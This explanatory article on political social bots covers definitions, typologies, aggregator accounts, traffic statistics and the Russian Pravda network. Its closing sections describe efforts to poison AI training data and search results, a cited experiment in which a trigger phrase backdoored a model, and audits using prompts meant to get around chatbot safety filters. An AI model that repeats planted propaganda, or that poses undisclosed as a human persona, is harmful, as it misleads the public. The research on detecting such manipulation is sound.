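# Social bots in political communication, from aggregator accounts to conversational bots that pass as human

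## What is a social bot, and what is often mistaken for one?

A social bot is a social media account that software runs, wholly or in part. The term covers very different accounts. One works roughly like a news ticker, posting the headline and link of each new story in a newspaper's feed and never replying to anyone. Another poses as an invented man in Ohio, replies to strangers' posts about immigration, and answers their objections with relevant arguments. Journalists, researchers and legislators call both of them bots, so a count of bots in an election debate may include both, even though only the second argues with people. A social bot is also a political bot if someone uses it to take part in political communication or to affect it.

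This definition leaves out motive and deceit. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) argue for a similarly neutral definition, in which a bot is an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content on a platform, or forms and dissolves relationships there. They note that the same technology can serve good or bad ends, and one of their harmless examples is @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information. Other researchers build malice or the imitation of humans into the term. Under the neutral definition, any count of bots will include many harmless accounts. Disclosure also becomes a separate matter, and a bot is undisclosed if its account does not tell users that it is automated.

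### The parts of a social bot

Every social bot needs a profile on the platform, a technical means of acting through that profile, and a program that determines what the account does (Assenmacher et al., 2020, *Demystifying Social Bots*).

A social bot has an ordinary profile, with a name, a picture and a history of posts. It often acts through an application programming interface (API), the platform's official channel for software. To post, the program sends the platform's server a short structured message containing a key that identifies the account, the requested action and the text, and the server publishes the post. The program can also use the API to read posts, search for a keyword or follow other accounts. Alternatively, the software can control an app or browser. In a browser, it loads the page as a person's browser would, finds the text box and the button in the page's code, and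 simulates typing and clicking.

Which of these routes a bot takes affects how it can be stopped. A platform can limit or withdraw the keys to its API, but this does not stop a bot that operates through a browser. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) judged that most Twitter bots then on sale relied on the public API, so tighter API rules would probably have removed many of them.

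The program behind the headline account can be very short, just a loop that fetches the feed every few minutes, compares it with a list of stories already posted, and posts whatever is new. The program behind the arguing account has to find a suitable thread, read the posts there, write a reply that fits, and keep the invented biography consistent over time. The two accounts may have similar profiles and use the same API, and nearly all the difference between them is in the program, which outsiders cannot see.

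Writing the reply was long the hard part, but operators now usually leave it to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and adjusting it after each error. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. It then writes one word at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the preceding text. Given a description of the man in Ohio and the thread so far, it produces a new reply in his style. The model has no social media account, so the bot's program sends it the thread and posts the reply it returns.

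Before ChatGPT was released, Assenmacher and colleagues surveyed the bots on sale and the free code in public repositories. The overwhelming majority of the tools they found automated single tasks, and the autonomous "opinion machines" described in press reports were not readily available. Anyone who can write a modest program can now use a language model to build one.

### How one word came to cover so much

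"Bot" is short for robot, and Gorwa and Guilbeault trace how programmers applied the word to one kind of software after another. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that played a psychoanalyst by answering typed remarks with phrases from a prepared list. People later called programs that converse with users chatbots. As the web grew in the 1990s, search engines came to rely on web crawlers, programs that fetch page after page and index the contents. Users called these programs robots, spiders and bots more or less interchangeably. Badly written crawlers could overwhelm a server, so engineers agreed on a convention, the robots.txt file, in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone.

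Security researchers in the 2000s used "bot" differently, to mean an ordinary computer that malware had infected and that a stranger controlled remotely. A network of such machines was a botnet, and the largest botnets sent billions of spam emails a day from hundreds of thousands of computers. On social media, a botnet is a group of bots under one operator, and it need not involve any infected machines.

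Twitter followed in 2006. It had an open API and encouraged outside developers to automate. Automated accounts multiplied there, and researchers began to call them bots too. As early as 2010, someone used a small network of them to smear a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. But automated political posting is older than social networks. In *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot*, Fowler (2026) recalls an account named Serdar Argic on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. In the spring of 1994, the account searched the groups every day for any mention of Turkey, which could include a question about cooking a Thanksgiving turkey, and answered each one with a long denial of the Armenian genocide.

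### Why web traffic figures do not count social bots

All of the older meanings of "bot" are still in use, and people regularly cite a figure about one sort of bot as evidence about another. The most common example is the claim that at least half of the internet is bots. A frequent source is the *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, a French security and technology group, which found that automated traffic made up 53 percent of the web traffic the company observed in 2025. Thales defines a bot as any software application that runs automated tasks on the internet. Benign programs, such as the crawlers of search engines and AI companies, account for 13 of the 53 percentage points. The other 40 are what Thales calls bad bots, which include programs that copy a site's content, try stolen passwords on login pages, or buy up goods for resale. Many of these are malicious, but they are not accounts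 that take part in political debate.

Gorwa and Guilbeault objected to this use of the figure in 2018, when some scholars were already citing it. They explained that the bots in question were really crawlers, scrapers and similar programs. By Thales's numbers, benign crawlers are now the smaller part, so the objection needs a slightly different basis. The figure is unsuitable because it measures requests to websites rather than accounts or posts. A crawler can send millions of requests without communicating with anyone, while a bot could argue with someone all evening using only a few dozen.

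The bot share of web traffic also depends on which requests are counted. Cloudflare, an American company whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web, publishes data on automated requests. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, reported from that data that bots made 57.4 percent of requests for web pages themselves in the week to 5 June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives a bot share of 34.8 percent for June when every request is counted, including those for the images and other files that a page loads. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites an analyst who explains such discrepancies by noting that no provider sees the whole web and the industry has no standard measure.

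Changes in bots' share of web traffic are also weak evidence about politics, because a large part of crawling now collects text for AI systems. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put training at 52 percent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, up from 22 percent in the spring of 2025. TechnologyChecker gives a bot share of 76.6 percent for Singapore and 11.8 percent for Mexico, because Singapore is a hub for data centres. These figures do not show how many participants in a political thread are programs. Ng and Carley counted accounts instead of traffic and classed about 20 percent of some 200 million Twitter users as bots, though the reliability of their detection software is a separate question.

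Figures for automated web requests are easily mistaken for figures about social media accounts. Fowler's essay opens by stating that more than half of internet traffic comes from bots, then tells readers that they have probably met one in a late-night argument over Medicare or immigration. The essay is right, however, about a more recent case of the same confusion.

On 8, 9 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian search and technology company. Cloudflare's public chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to about 0.4 percent of its recent peak. In *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, Allnutt (2026) reported that, according to researchers, the lost traffic came mostly from Yandex's own search crawlers, and requests to social media were a negligible part of what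 Cloudflare had measured. Social media users had shared the chart as proof that Russian accounts supporting Germany's far-right AfD party, Reform UK and Donald Trump's movement had gone silent, and on 12 October the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told a forum in Warsaw that there had been fewer bots on social media since the strikes.

Only social media data could show whether Russian social bots went quiet that week, and that evidence is mixed. LetsData, a firm that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked bot networks kept to their usual weekly pattern, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*. A month later Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, described a study by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA, which found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on 8 and 11 October on three of the five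 topics it tracked. This is at best an indirect sign that bots were less active, because people also write pro-Kremlin messages, and some are paid to do so.

### False accounts that people run

A sockpuppet is a false identity that a person operates by hand. When people use sockpuppets together to push a political line, particularly for a government, the press tends to call them trolls, though internet scholars use that word for something rather different. The best-known employer of such people is the Internet Research Agency, outside St Petersburg, which reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted pro-Russian material under invented profiles. Around the 2016 US presidential election, British and American commentators used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. Gorwa and Guilbeault document this habit and found it among researchers too, citing an online experiment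 that Munger published in 2017, in which the "bots" were accounts that the experimenter controlled manually.

Accounts run by hand should be taken as seriously as bots. In May 2016 two Facebook pages run by operators in Russia, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, called opposing rallies for the same hour outside an Islamic centre in Houston. According to Fowler, about ten protesters and more than fifty counterprotesters turned up, and the police had to keep them apart. An operation like this needs no bots, so counting bots would not reveal it.

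Software mainly changes cost and scale, since one operator can run far more automated accounts than anyone could manage by hand. Automated and human-run accounts also need different remedies, so restricting an API does nothing about paid writers or the poorly paid "clickworkers" whom campaigns hire to like and share posts. Clickworkers do the same job as bots, but because they are people, they behave enough like ordinary users to get past filters that look for automation.

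Hybrid accounts, which researchers often call cyborgs, fall between bots and sockpuppets. Chu and colleagues gave an early definition in 2010, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", but nobody has settled how much assistance makes an account a hybrid. Gorwa and Guilbeault raise the cases of a person who schedules posts with a tool such as TweetDeck and a broadcaster whose account posts automatically under occasional human supervision. They also point to the 2017 British general election, when some users volunteered their own, genuine profiles to be automated part of the time for a political cause. Because the working definition covers partial automation, hybrids count as social bots here. Their influence probably depends less on the amount of automation than on which task the software does, since a program that schedules a person's own words adds much less to a debate than one that writes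 them.

Social bots can be grouped by the task their software does. An aggregator account collects content from websites or feeds and republishes it as simple posts. An amplifier bot likes, shares or repeats content, or follows accounts, to make them look more popular. A scripted replier answers posts with fixed or template text when a rule is met, such as when a keyword appears. Serdar Argic, for example, replied to posts containing the word "Turkey". A hybrid account is run partly by software and partly by a person, and its software may do any of these tasks. A conversational bot writes new replies that fit the exchange, now usually with a large language model.

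## How have researchers sorted social bots into types?

Researchers have sorted social bots by the task their software performs, their operators' intentions, how closely they imitate people, their role in politics and their technical sophistication. Some researchers wanted to build better detectors, while others wanted to advise legislators or describe what bots were doing in one country. As a result, an account that counts as a social bot in one study may not count as one in another, and two studies of the same debate can report very different numbers of bots.

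### Intent and imitation

The most common division is between benign and malicious bots. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) used it in *The Rise of Social Bots*, a review of the dangers of bots and ways to detect them. Their benign bots include simple news feeds and the automatic responders that companies use to answer customers. Malicious bots are designed to do harm, for instance by spreading rumours or malware, or by faking support for a politician. During the 2010 US midterm elections, operators used bots to support some candidates and smear others, posting thousands of tweets that linked to websites carrying fake news.

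However, the intent behind a bot does not reliably predict its effect. After the Boston marathon bombing, false accusations circulated widely on Twitter, and Ferrara and colleagues attribute this mostly to bots that retweeted posts without checking them. Their creators may have meant only to pass on news.

Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, added a second dimension. They searched for peer-reviewed work on bots that run social media accounts and reviewed 103 papers. Of these, 52 used the word "malicious" for some bots and 20 used "benign", but the papers disagreed on whether a social bot has to pass itself off as a person. Stieglitz and colleagues therefore treated intent and imitation as independent and combined them in a grid. They also added a neutral level of intent, for bots that are neither useful nor harmful. The grid looks like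 this, with some of their examples:

| Imitation of humans | Malicious | Neutral | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bots that fake grassroots support; copies of real users' accounts | Joke-writing bots | Chatbots that answer questions |
| Low to none | Spam bots; bots that copy articles to earn money from clicks | Nonsense bots | News bots; earthquake warning bots; Wikipedia editing bots |

Stieglitz and colleagues reserve the name "social bot" for the top row of their grid. The grid is meant to give researchers a shared vocabulary, so they can tell whether two findings concern the same type of account. It may also help with detection, since a method that finds spam bots could easily miss bots that behave like people.

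One weakness of the grid is that "imitation" covers both sounding human and posing as a human. The joke-writing bots are in the top row because their posts read much like a person's, yet Stieglitz and colleagues note that these bots do not hide what they are and often carry a label in their profiles. The distinction matters more now that a language model can write fluent text for any account, labelled or not.

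Researchers can also disagree about how far a given bot imitates people. Abokhodair and colleagues studied a botnet active on Twitter during the Syrian war. Stieglitz and colleagues classed it as high in imitation. Ferrara and colleagues cite the same study as a sign that some advanced bots no longer try to mimic people, and instead post irrelevant material to draw attention away from a subject.

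According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), most known bots are either benign accounts that make no attempt to seem human or malicious ones that try hard to. This pattern may encourage people to treat imitation as evidence of bad intent. But Stieglitz and colleagues found little research on benign bots that imitate people, and they could not tell whether such bots are rare or whether researchers are less interested in them.

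In *Disruptive and destructive?*, Choong and Wang proposed a typology for the public relations industry that sorts social bots by intent and autonomy, rather than by intent and imitation.

### Function and political role

Gorwa and Guilbeault propose three questions to ask about any bot, rather than a fixed list of types. The first is how the technology works (structure), including whether it uses the API, whether it has a set number of responses or learns from conversations, and whether a person takes part. The second is what the bot can do (function), such as pose as a human, converse with individuals or send the same message to everyone. The third is what people deploy it for and what social effect it has (use).

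They wanted to help policymakers, because a rule about one of these matters can have unintended effects on another. For example, Twitter removed ImpostorBuster, a bot built to combat antisemitism and hate speech, without explaining why. Gorwa and Guilbeault think the removal was probably automatic, perhaps because the bot exceeded a rate limit after hostile users had reported it. If so, Twitter acted on the bot's structure without considering its use. The three questions produce a description of each bot rather than a category, so they are of little help to someone who wants to count bots by type.

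Dubois and McKelvey (2018), in *Canada*, drew their categories from the bots they found in Canadian politics. Amplifiers promote a message or channel by gaming digital systems, and dampeners suppress or remove information. Transparency bots disclose information to the public. One, @gccaedits, tweeted whenever someone at a Canadian government internet address edited Wikipedia anonymously. Servant bots help maintain services and infrastructure.

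These categories depend on what a bot does for or to other people, and the same software can fall into more than one. In an earlier working paper, *Computational Propaganda in Canada*, McKelvey and Dubois (2017) describe the case of Benjamin Perrin, a law professor who commented on a hashtag celebrating Prime Minister Stephen Harper's resignation. He received one negative reply around noon, and by mid-afternoon it had more than 1,000 likes and retweets, which he traced to bots. The bots acted as amplifiers, but McKelvey and Dubois class them as dampeners because the reply's apparent popularity discouraged Perrin from tweeting. Their dampeners also include botnets that knock websites offline by flooding them with requests, although these botnets need no social media accounts.

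### From simple bots to "intelligent" ones

Other researchers rank bots by technical ability. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, built bots of different complexity to see how much work each would take. Their simplest bot watched Twitter for chosen topics and replied to each matching post with a greeting. An experienced programmer could write it in less than an hour, using no more than 30 lines of code. With a different line of text, it could have replied with a political slogan instead, which would make it a scripted replier of the simplest kind.

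A more advanced version imitated a person's habits by taking daily pauses for sleep or work, keeping its posting to a plausible level, and varying its timing at random. To gain an audience, it followed other users, waited about a day to see whether they followed back, and unfollowed those who did not. The team wrote this software in less than two days. They ran 30 such accounts with the German television station Pro7, and the accounts gained about 1,350 followers in just over a week. When the team revealed the experiment, some followers were amused and others were angry.

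However, people had written the material that the 30 accounts posted. Grimme and colleagues judged that automating the writing would have taken far more effort than everything else and produced repetitive, less credible text. They called this combination of automated behaviour and human writing a hybrid bot and considered it the most promising design at the time.

In *Openbots*, Assenmacher, Frischlich and colleagues (2019) rank social bots in three classes: simple bots, advanced bots that imitate human behaviour, and "intelligent" bots that act on their own and write their own content. The "intelligent" class was hypothetical, since nobody had yet found a representative set of examples. The researchers examined the descriptions of 40,301 collections of public bot code and found that machine learning played only a minor role.

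Bruns (2025), in *Detecting New Types of Social Bots*, reports from a talk by Grimme that the code-sharing site GitHub had about 40,000 collections of social bot code in 2020 and about 145,000 in 2025. Many of the 2025 collections use large language models. These are counts of code, not working accounts, so they do not show how many such bots are in use.

### Fifteen archetypes

The most detailed recent scheme is in *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University (Ng, 2026). Ng reviewed 39 papers on types of bot and found that most of their categories came from a single event or dataset, with no systematic rule for assigning accounts to them. Ng merged the types in the literature into fifteen archetypes. Seven depend mainly on behaviour, including amplifiers and "bridging agents", which connect separate groups of users. The other eight depend mainly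 on content, including news agents and conversational agents. An earlier scheme, in *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016), covered both benign and malicious Twitter bots and sorted them by how they handle content, into broadcast, consumption and spam bots.

Ng's scheme is meant for sorting large numbers of accounts by computer, so many of its archetypes have a measurable test. In one study, an account was a repeater if it had posted repeated text at least three times. A news agent either has the word "news" in its profile or posts material that is 90 percent headline-like. The test for cyborgs, or hybrid accounts, is indirect, because it requires a detector's classification of the account to switch between bot and human more than three times, with a sizeable change in the bot score. This test is convenient, but it could also catch an ordinary person whose account the detector can't classify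 consistently.

An account can belong to several archetypes at once. For example, a news agent that posts on a schedule is also an announcer. The classification does not depend on intent, and Ng lists good and bad uses for nearly every archetype. Amplifiers can spread government news in a crisis or push divisive stories about another country. Conversational agents can comfort people under stress or address them in racist terms. Ng concludes that regulators should judge bots by their content and behaviour instead of treating automation itself as the offence.

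### What makes an account a social bot?

These schemes differ in which accounts they include as well as in how they subdivide them. Stieglitz and colleagues classify a newspaper feed that posts headlines and never replies as a bot but not a social bot. They argue that "social" should refer to an account that pretends to be a person one could interact with, not just any account on social media. Ferrara and colleagues define a social bot as software that tries to "emulate and possibly alter" human behaviour. This would seem to exclude the newspaper feed too, yet they list simple news feeds among their benign social bots.

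Grimme and colleagues define social bots by communication. Their definition includes chatbots and phone assistants such as Siri, whether or not they have social media accounts, but excludes "curator bots", which collect and present content without much communication. A headline feed is hard to classify under this definition. It collects content, as curator bots do, but it also broadcasts that content to followers, and Grimme and colleagues count spam bots as social because they broadcast.

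In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) define bots as social media accounts that are totally or partially automated. They prefer automation as a criterion because it is objective, whereas judging intent, imitation and type of activity is more subjective. The headline feed is a bot under this definition. Ng compares 18 academic definitions from 2016 to 2024. Nearly all mention software or automation, and only five mention emulating or impersonating people.

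The automation criterion is objective, but outsiders have to estimate automation from behaviour, and their estimates may be wrong. Partial automation is also widespread. Cresci and colleagues point out that staff with dedicated software usually manage the accounts of public figures such as members of the US Congress. If that software schedules posts, a senator's account would be a bot under a strict reading of the definition.

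Some researchers include hostile intent in the definition of a social bot. Stieglitz and colleagues cite Boshmaf and colleagues, who say a social bot controls an account that an adversary owns or has hijacked. Intent matters a great deal to a court or an election authority, but outsiders can rarely observe it. A retweeting bot that a campaign bought to deceive voters may look just like one that an admirer of the candidate set up as a hobby.

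Automation therefore seems the best basis for deciding which accounts to count. Researchers can then establish how closely each account imitates humans and what its operator intends. The choice of definition has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose an election debate contains 1,000 automated accounts, of which 600 are headline feeds, 350 are purchased retweeters with bare profiles and 50 are invented people whose posts come from a language model. A researcher who counts by automation will report 1,000 social bots, one who requires close imitation of humans will report 50, and one who counts only malicious bots might report 400 if there were a way to prove intent. All three would be right by their own definitions, which is why Cresci and colleagues insist that a detector should be tested against the definition it was built for.

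### What "sophistication" consists of

A bot described as sophisticated is not necessarily better than a crude one in every respect. Grimme and colleagues built a simple bot that answered people and an advanced bot whose main parts followed users and posted prepared material at believable hours. The advanced bot looked more like a person but was no better at conversation.

At least five properties are involved, and they can vary separately:

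- **Source of content.** A bot can copy from a feed, share other accounts' posts, draw on a stock of human writing, fill in templates, or use a language model.
- **Replies.** Some bots answer people and others only post. A bot with an excellent language model may still never reply to anyone.
- **Disclosure.** Telling users that an account is automated takes one line in a profile and no technical skill.
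- **Human steering.** A person may choose a feed once and leave the bot alone, or approve every post. The amount can differ from task to task, as with the Pro7 accounts, which found their own followers but posted what people had written.
- **Coordination.** This belongs to a group of accounts, and each member can be very simple. In posts about China and Taiwan in 2021, Ng and colleagues found a few core accounts that wrote tweets and a ring of others that retweeted them in random order until each had shared every one.

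The table below uses these properties to describe typical accounts of four kinds. A real account of any kind could differ in one or more properties.

| | Headline feed | Purchased retweeter | Labelled chatbot | Undisclosed language-model persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of content | A newspaper's feed | Other accounts' posts | A language model | A language model |
| Replies to people | No | No | Yes, when someone addresses it | Yes, and it looks for threads to join |
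| Discloses automation | Sometimes | No | Yes | No |
| Human steering | Someone chooses the feed once | The seller or buyer chooses what to share | A developer writes its instructions | An operator writes the biography and picks the topics |
| Coordinates with other accounts | No | Usually, with others from the same seller | No | Sometimes |

The table doesn't give a single ranking of the four types. The retweeter ranks lowest on writing because it produces no text of its own, but it is more likely than the chatbot to be part of an organised group. The chatbot and the persona may run on the same language model and produce equally fluent replies. They differ mainly in that the chatbot is labelled as a bot.

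The published schemes classify these accounts differently. Stieglitz and colleagues would probably put both the chatbot and the persona in their high-imitation row, though only the persona misleads anyone about what it is. Grimme and colleagues call the chatbot the most popular type of social bot, whereas Gorwa and Guilbeault regard most chatbots as functionally separate from the bots that post on social media. In the Canadian scheme, the retweeter is an amplifier when it promotes a candidate and may become a dampener when it promotes attacks on a critic. That scheme has no separate category for the persona, which tries to persuade people by arguing with them. The persona could fit at least two of Ng's categories, conversational agent and "social influence agent".

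### Sophistication and influence

A more sophisticated bot is not necessarily more influential, because influence also depends on how many people see the posts, who those people are and whether the posts affect what they think or do. The 30 Pro7 accounts deceived many of their followers, but when they tried to make a hashtag popular, it appeared only briefly among Germany's top 100 topics and no significant trend followed. The bots that spread accusations after the Boston bombing used no technique more advanced than retweeting.

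Grimme and colleagues argue that costs rise quickly as a bot becomes more human-like, and that a simple bot may already have enough effect to satisfy its operator. Language models have since made it much cheaper to write a bot's messages, but they do not provide an audience for them.

Simple bots often fail to attract an audience. McKelvey and Dubois describe @hashtag_cdnpoli, an account that retweeted Canadian political news and had 292 followers by May 2017, after posting 26,000 tweets. It was one of at least five accounts resembling amplifier bots that they found among some three million tweets from the 2015 Canadian election campaign. They could not trace any effect on the election to these accounts.

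Ng argues that bots gain influence mainly by acting together, more than through individual accounts. If that is right, coordination deserves more attention than fluency, and a group of simple retweet bots could matter more than one bot that writes fluently. Coordination and fluency can also occur together, as in an AI swarm, where many conversational bots work as a group.

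## How do aggregator accounts work, and can they matter politically?

An aggregator account uses a program to republish what other people have written. The operator chooses the program's sources and selection criteria once, and the program then applies them for months or years. The program adds no arguments of its own, so any political slant in the account's posts comes from the operator's choices.

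### From headline to post

Suppose an invented newspaper, the *Millbrook Herald*, publishes a story at ten past two under the headline "Two migrants charged over Millbrook burglary". Its website also adds the story to a feed, a plain file that lists the latest stories with a title, link, time and identifying code for each. An aggregator account could turn the story into a post in four steps:

1. The program downloads the feed every ten minutes and compares the codes with a list of those it has already handled. At twenty past two it finds a new one. If a site has no feed, the program can read the headlines off the front page, or search the platform for a keyword instead.
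2. It applies a filter. This operator wants titles that contain "migrant" and also "charged", "arrested" or "police", so the headline passes.
3. It fits the item into a template, which might consist of the title, the newspaper's name, the link and the hashtag #Millbrook.
4. It holds the post until six o'clock, when the operator expects more people to be online, sends it to the platform and adds the code to its list.

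On the same day, the *Herald* also published "Burglaries in Millbrook fall for third year" and "Migrant nurses keep Millbrook ward open", but neither passed the filter. After a month the account may have posted twenty headlines about migrants, all accurate and all about crime. A follower who reads little else about the town could easily conclude that migrants commit most of its burglaries, and a fact-checker would find no false post to correct.

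The other settings can have similar effects. An operator who lists only newspapers of one political leaning gets a one-sided account without any keyword filter. The hashtag determines who sees the post, and typing an anti-immigration slogan once in place of #Millbrook would attach it to every story. If the program reposts the burglary story on the eve of a local election and the template leaves out the date, an old event looks recent.

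The program also makes mistakes that an editor would catch. For example, the headline "Migrant charity charged twice for bus passes" would pass the filter. If the *Herald* later corrects its headline, the program skips the corrected version because the code is already on its list, so the uncorrected version stays up.

### News bots

Lokot and Diakopoulos, then at the University of Maryland, studied such accounts on Twitter in work published in 2015. According to the American Press Institute, they picked 60 news bots by hand through Google and Twitter searches, then wrote an algorithm that found 178 more. For each of the 238 bots, they recorded what material it used, how it processed that material, what it posted, and what service it provided.

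Most of the bots took their material from websites. Many combined stories from several sources, for example by collecting everything that mentioned a particular place. Others posted material from a single site to Twitter, as @TCEurope did with articles from the technology site TechCrunch Europe. The overwhelming majority existed to inform the public, and few analysed data or reacted to other users.

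The hand-picked bots tended to add something to their source, while the algorithm mostly found bots devoted to one subject, such as business, politics or Shakespeare. @DrunkBuzzfeed, for example, was a hand-picked bot that spliced BuzzFeed headlines together as a joke. People probably notice and remember amusing bots, so a hand-picked sample may understate how common plain feeds are.

Lokot and Diakopoulos could not work out where 45 percent of the bots got their content. In politics, failing to name sources may be a more serious omission than failing to label an account as a bot. Anyone who knows that an account reposts TechCrunch articles can judge the selection, whether a person or a program does the posting. But if an account called Millbrook News draws on three newspapers with the same owner, followers who do not know its sources cannot tell.

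### Aggregation as a civic tool

The same mechanism can help citizens watch their governments. The Canadian account @gccaedits, for example, tweeted about anonymous Wikipedia edits from government offices. For most of its history, Wikipedia publicly recorded the internet address of anyone who edited without logging in. A program could therefore read the site's list of recent changes, compare each address with the ranges that belong to government departments, and post a link to any edit that matched.

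Several bots in Lokot and Diakopoulos's sample did similar work. @stopandfrisk drew on a database of police stops compiled by the New York Civil Liberties Union, and @Treasury_io turned daily reports from the US Treasury into tweets. Another bot shared tweets in which members of Congress mentioned firearms. Its filter is technically much like the one in the Millbrook example, and it also leaves out most of what its sources publish.

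These bots can have an effect without a large following if a reporter reads their posts. Woolley and Howard (2016), in *These are the Droids You're Looking For*, presented bots as a tool for journalists, who often cannot report on most of the potential stories they come across. An edit to a minister's biography from inside the ministry could become a newspaper story even if only fifty people saw the bot's post. The operator's choice of what to monitor still matters, because a bot that watches one ministry's addresses and ignores the opposition's offices can embarrass only one side.

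### The Pew study of links on Twitter

Automated accounts once posted a very large share of the links on Twitter. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) examined about 1.2 million tweets that linked to 2,315 popular websites, posted by English-language users between 27 July and 11 September 2017. It classified accounts as bots or not using Botometer, software that uses features such as an account's age, how often it posts and who follows it to estimate how likely it is to be automated.

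Suspected bots posted 66 percent of the Twitter links studied. Their share was also 66 percent for links to news and current events sites, and 89 percent for links to aggregation sites, which mostly republish material from elsewhere. A story from an aggregation site had often been copied twice before it appeared on Twitter.

The 66 percent is a share of links, not of accounts. If one bot posts 200 links a day and 100 people post one each, the bot produces two thirds of the links but makes up about 1 percent of the accounts. Pew found that the 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 percent of all links to news sites, while the 500 most active human users posted 6 percent. The choice of websites probably also raised the bot share, because Pew selected the sites that tweets linked to most often, including tweets by bots.

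Suspected bots posted 57 percent of the links to news sites that featured politics, the lowest share for any type of news site in the study. Among sites with a mainly American readership, they posted 41 percent of links to those that liberals mostly shared and 44 percent of links to those that conservatives mostly shared, a difference that was not statistically significant. For sites with a mixed or centrist audience, the range was 57 to 66 percent. Pew therefore found no overall political lean, but individual accounts could still have been heavily one-sided, because equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing feeds would roughly cancel out in the total.

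Pew noted that Botometer misclassifies some accounts and that the study did not examine whether the content was true, who ran the bots or how many people saw their links. The suspected bots included accounts that retweeted links, so the total combines aggregators with amplifiers. It may also include news organisations' automated accounts, which only some researchers call bots. The figures describe Twitter in the summer of 2017, years before it became X and ended free access to its API, so they are not current.

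The lack of data on exposure is the most serious gap for anyone interested in influence. A count like Pew's would have given heavy weight to a prolific account with hardly any followers, such as @hashtag_cdnpoli in Canada. An aggregator without its own audience needs others to pass its material on, such as reporters, popular accounts or, more recently, AI systems.

### Copying articles for machines to read

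The Pravda network applies the same technique to websites. According to Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet, its hundreds of sites produce no original content and republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, often in translation. The sites are not social bots, because they are not accounts on a platform, but links to them reach social media. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports finding such links among the sources of Wikipedia articles, in the Community Notes that users attach to posts on X, and in chatbots' answers.

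NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network aims to influence AI models rather than human readers. DFRLab regards this aim as almost certain, but the evidence is indirect. For example, the English-language site's robots.txt file points crawlers to a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes the whole site easy to copy. Ordinary publishers also provide sitemaps, to appear in search results. The file therefore suggests that the operators want crawlers to find their pages, but not that they are targeting AI companies' crawlers.

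Copied articles can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and pass the pages they find to the language model along with the user's question. A Pravda page that ranks well can shape an answer soon after publication, but the chatbot's developer can block the site. The page can also end up in a model's training data. The problem is then much harder to correct, and DFRLab argues that the only remedy is to retrain the model in full.

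Researchers have little direct evidence about the training route. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use as training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 pages a year later. But a single monthly crawl covers about two billion pages, so even the later figure amounts to only about one page in 50,000.

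The researchers tested whether a model had learned from such pages by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could produce the rest. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. Most Pravda articles are newer than that, so they used other material. Given the start of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

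The same method failed with Reliable Russian News, a site from a different Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers remove duplicates and filter out poor-quality text, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. Some propaganda does not get into the archive. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, used scripts to load its articles in the browser. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it stored empty pages.

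A model that can complete an RT article will not necessarily repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about them. Llama 3.1 405B Base had not received the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It may well be harder to train a model to repeat as fact a political claim that thousands of other pages contradict.

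### How often chatbots repeat the material

Audits can measure how often chatbots repeat false claims, but they cannot always separate the two routes. The most alarming figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. The audit covered 15 false narratives, and NewsGuard did not disclose the results for each tool, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*.

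Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim.

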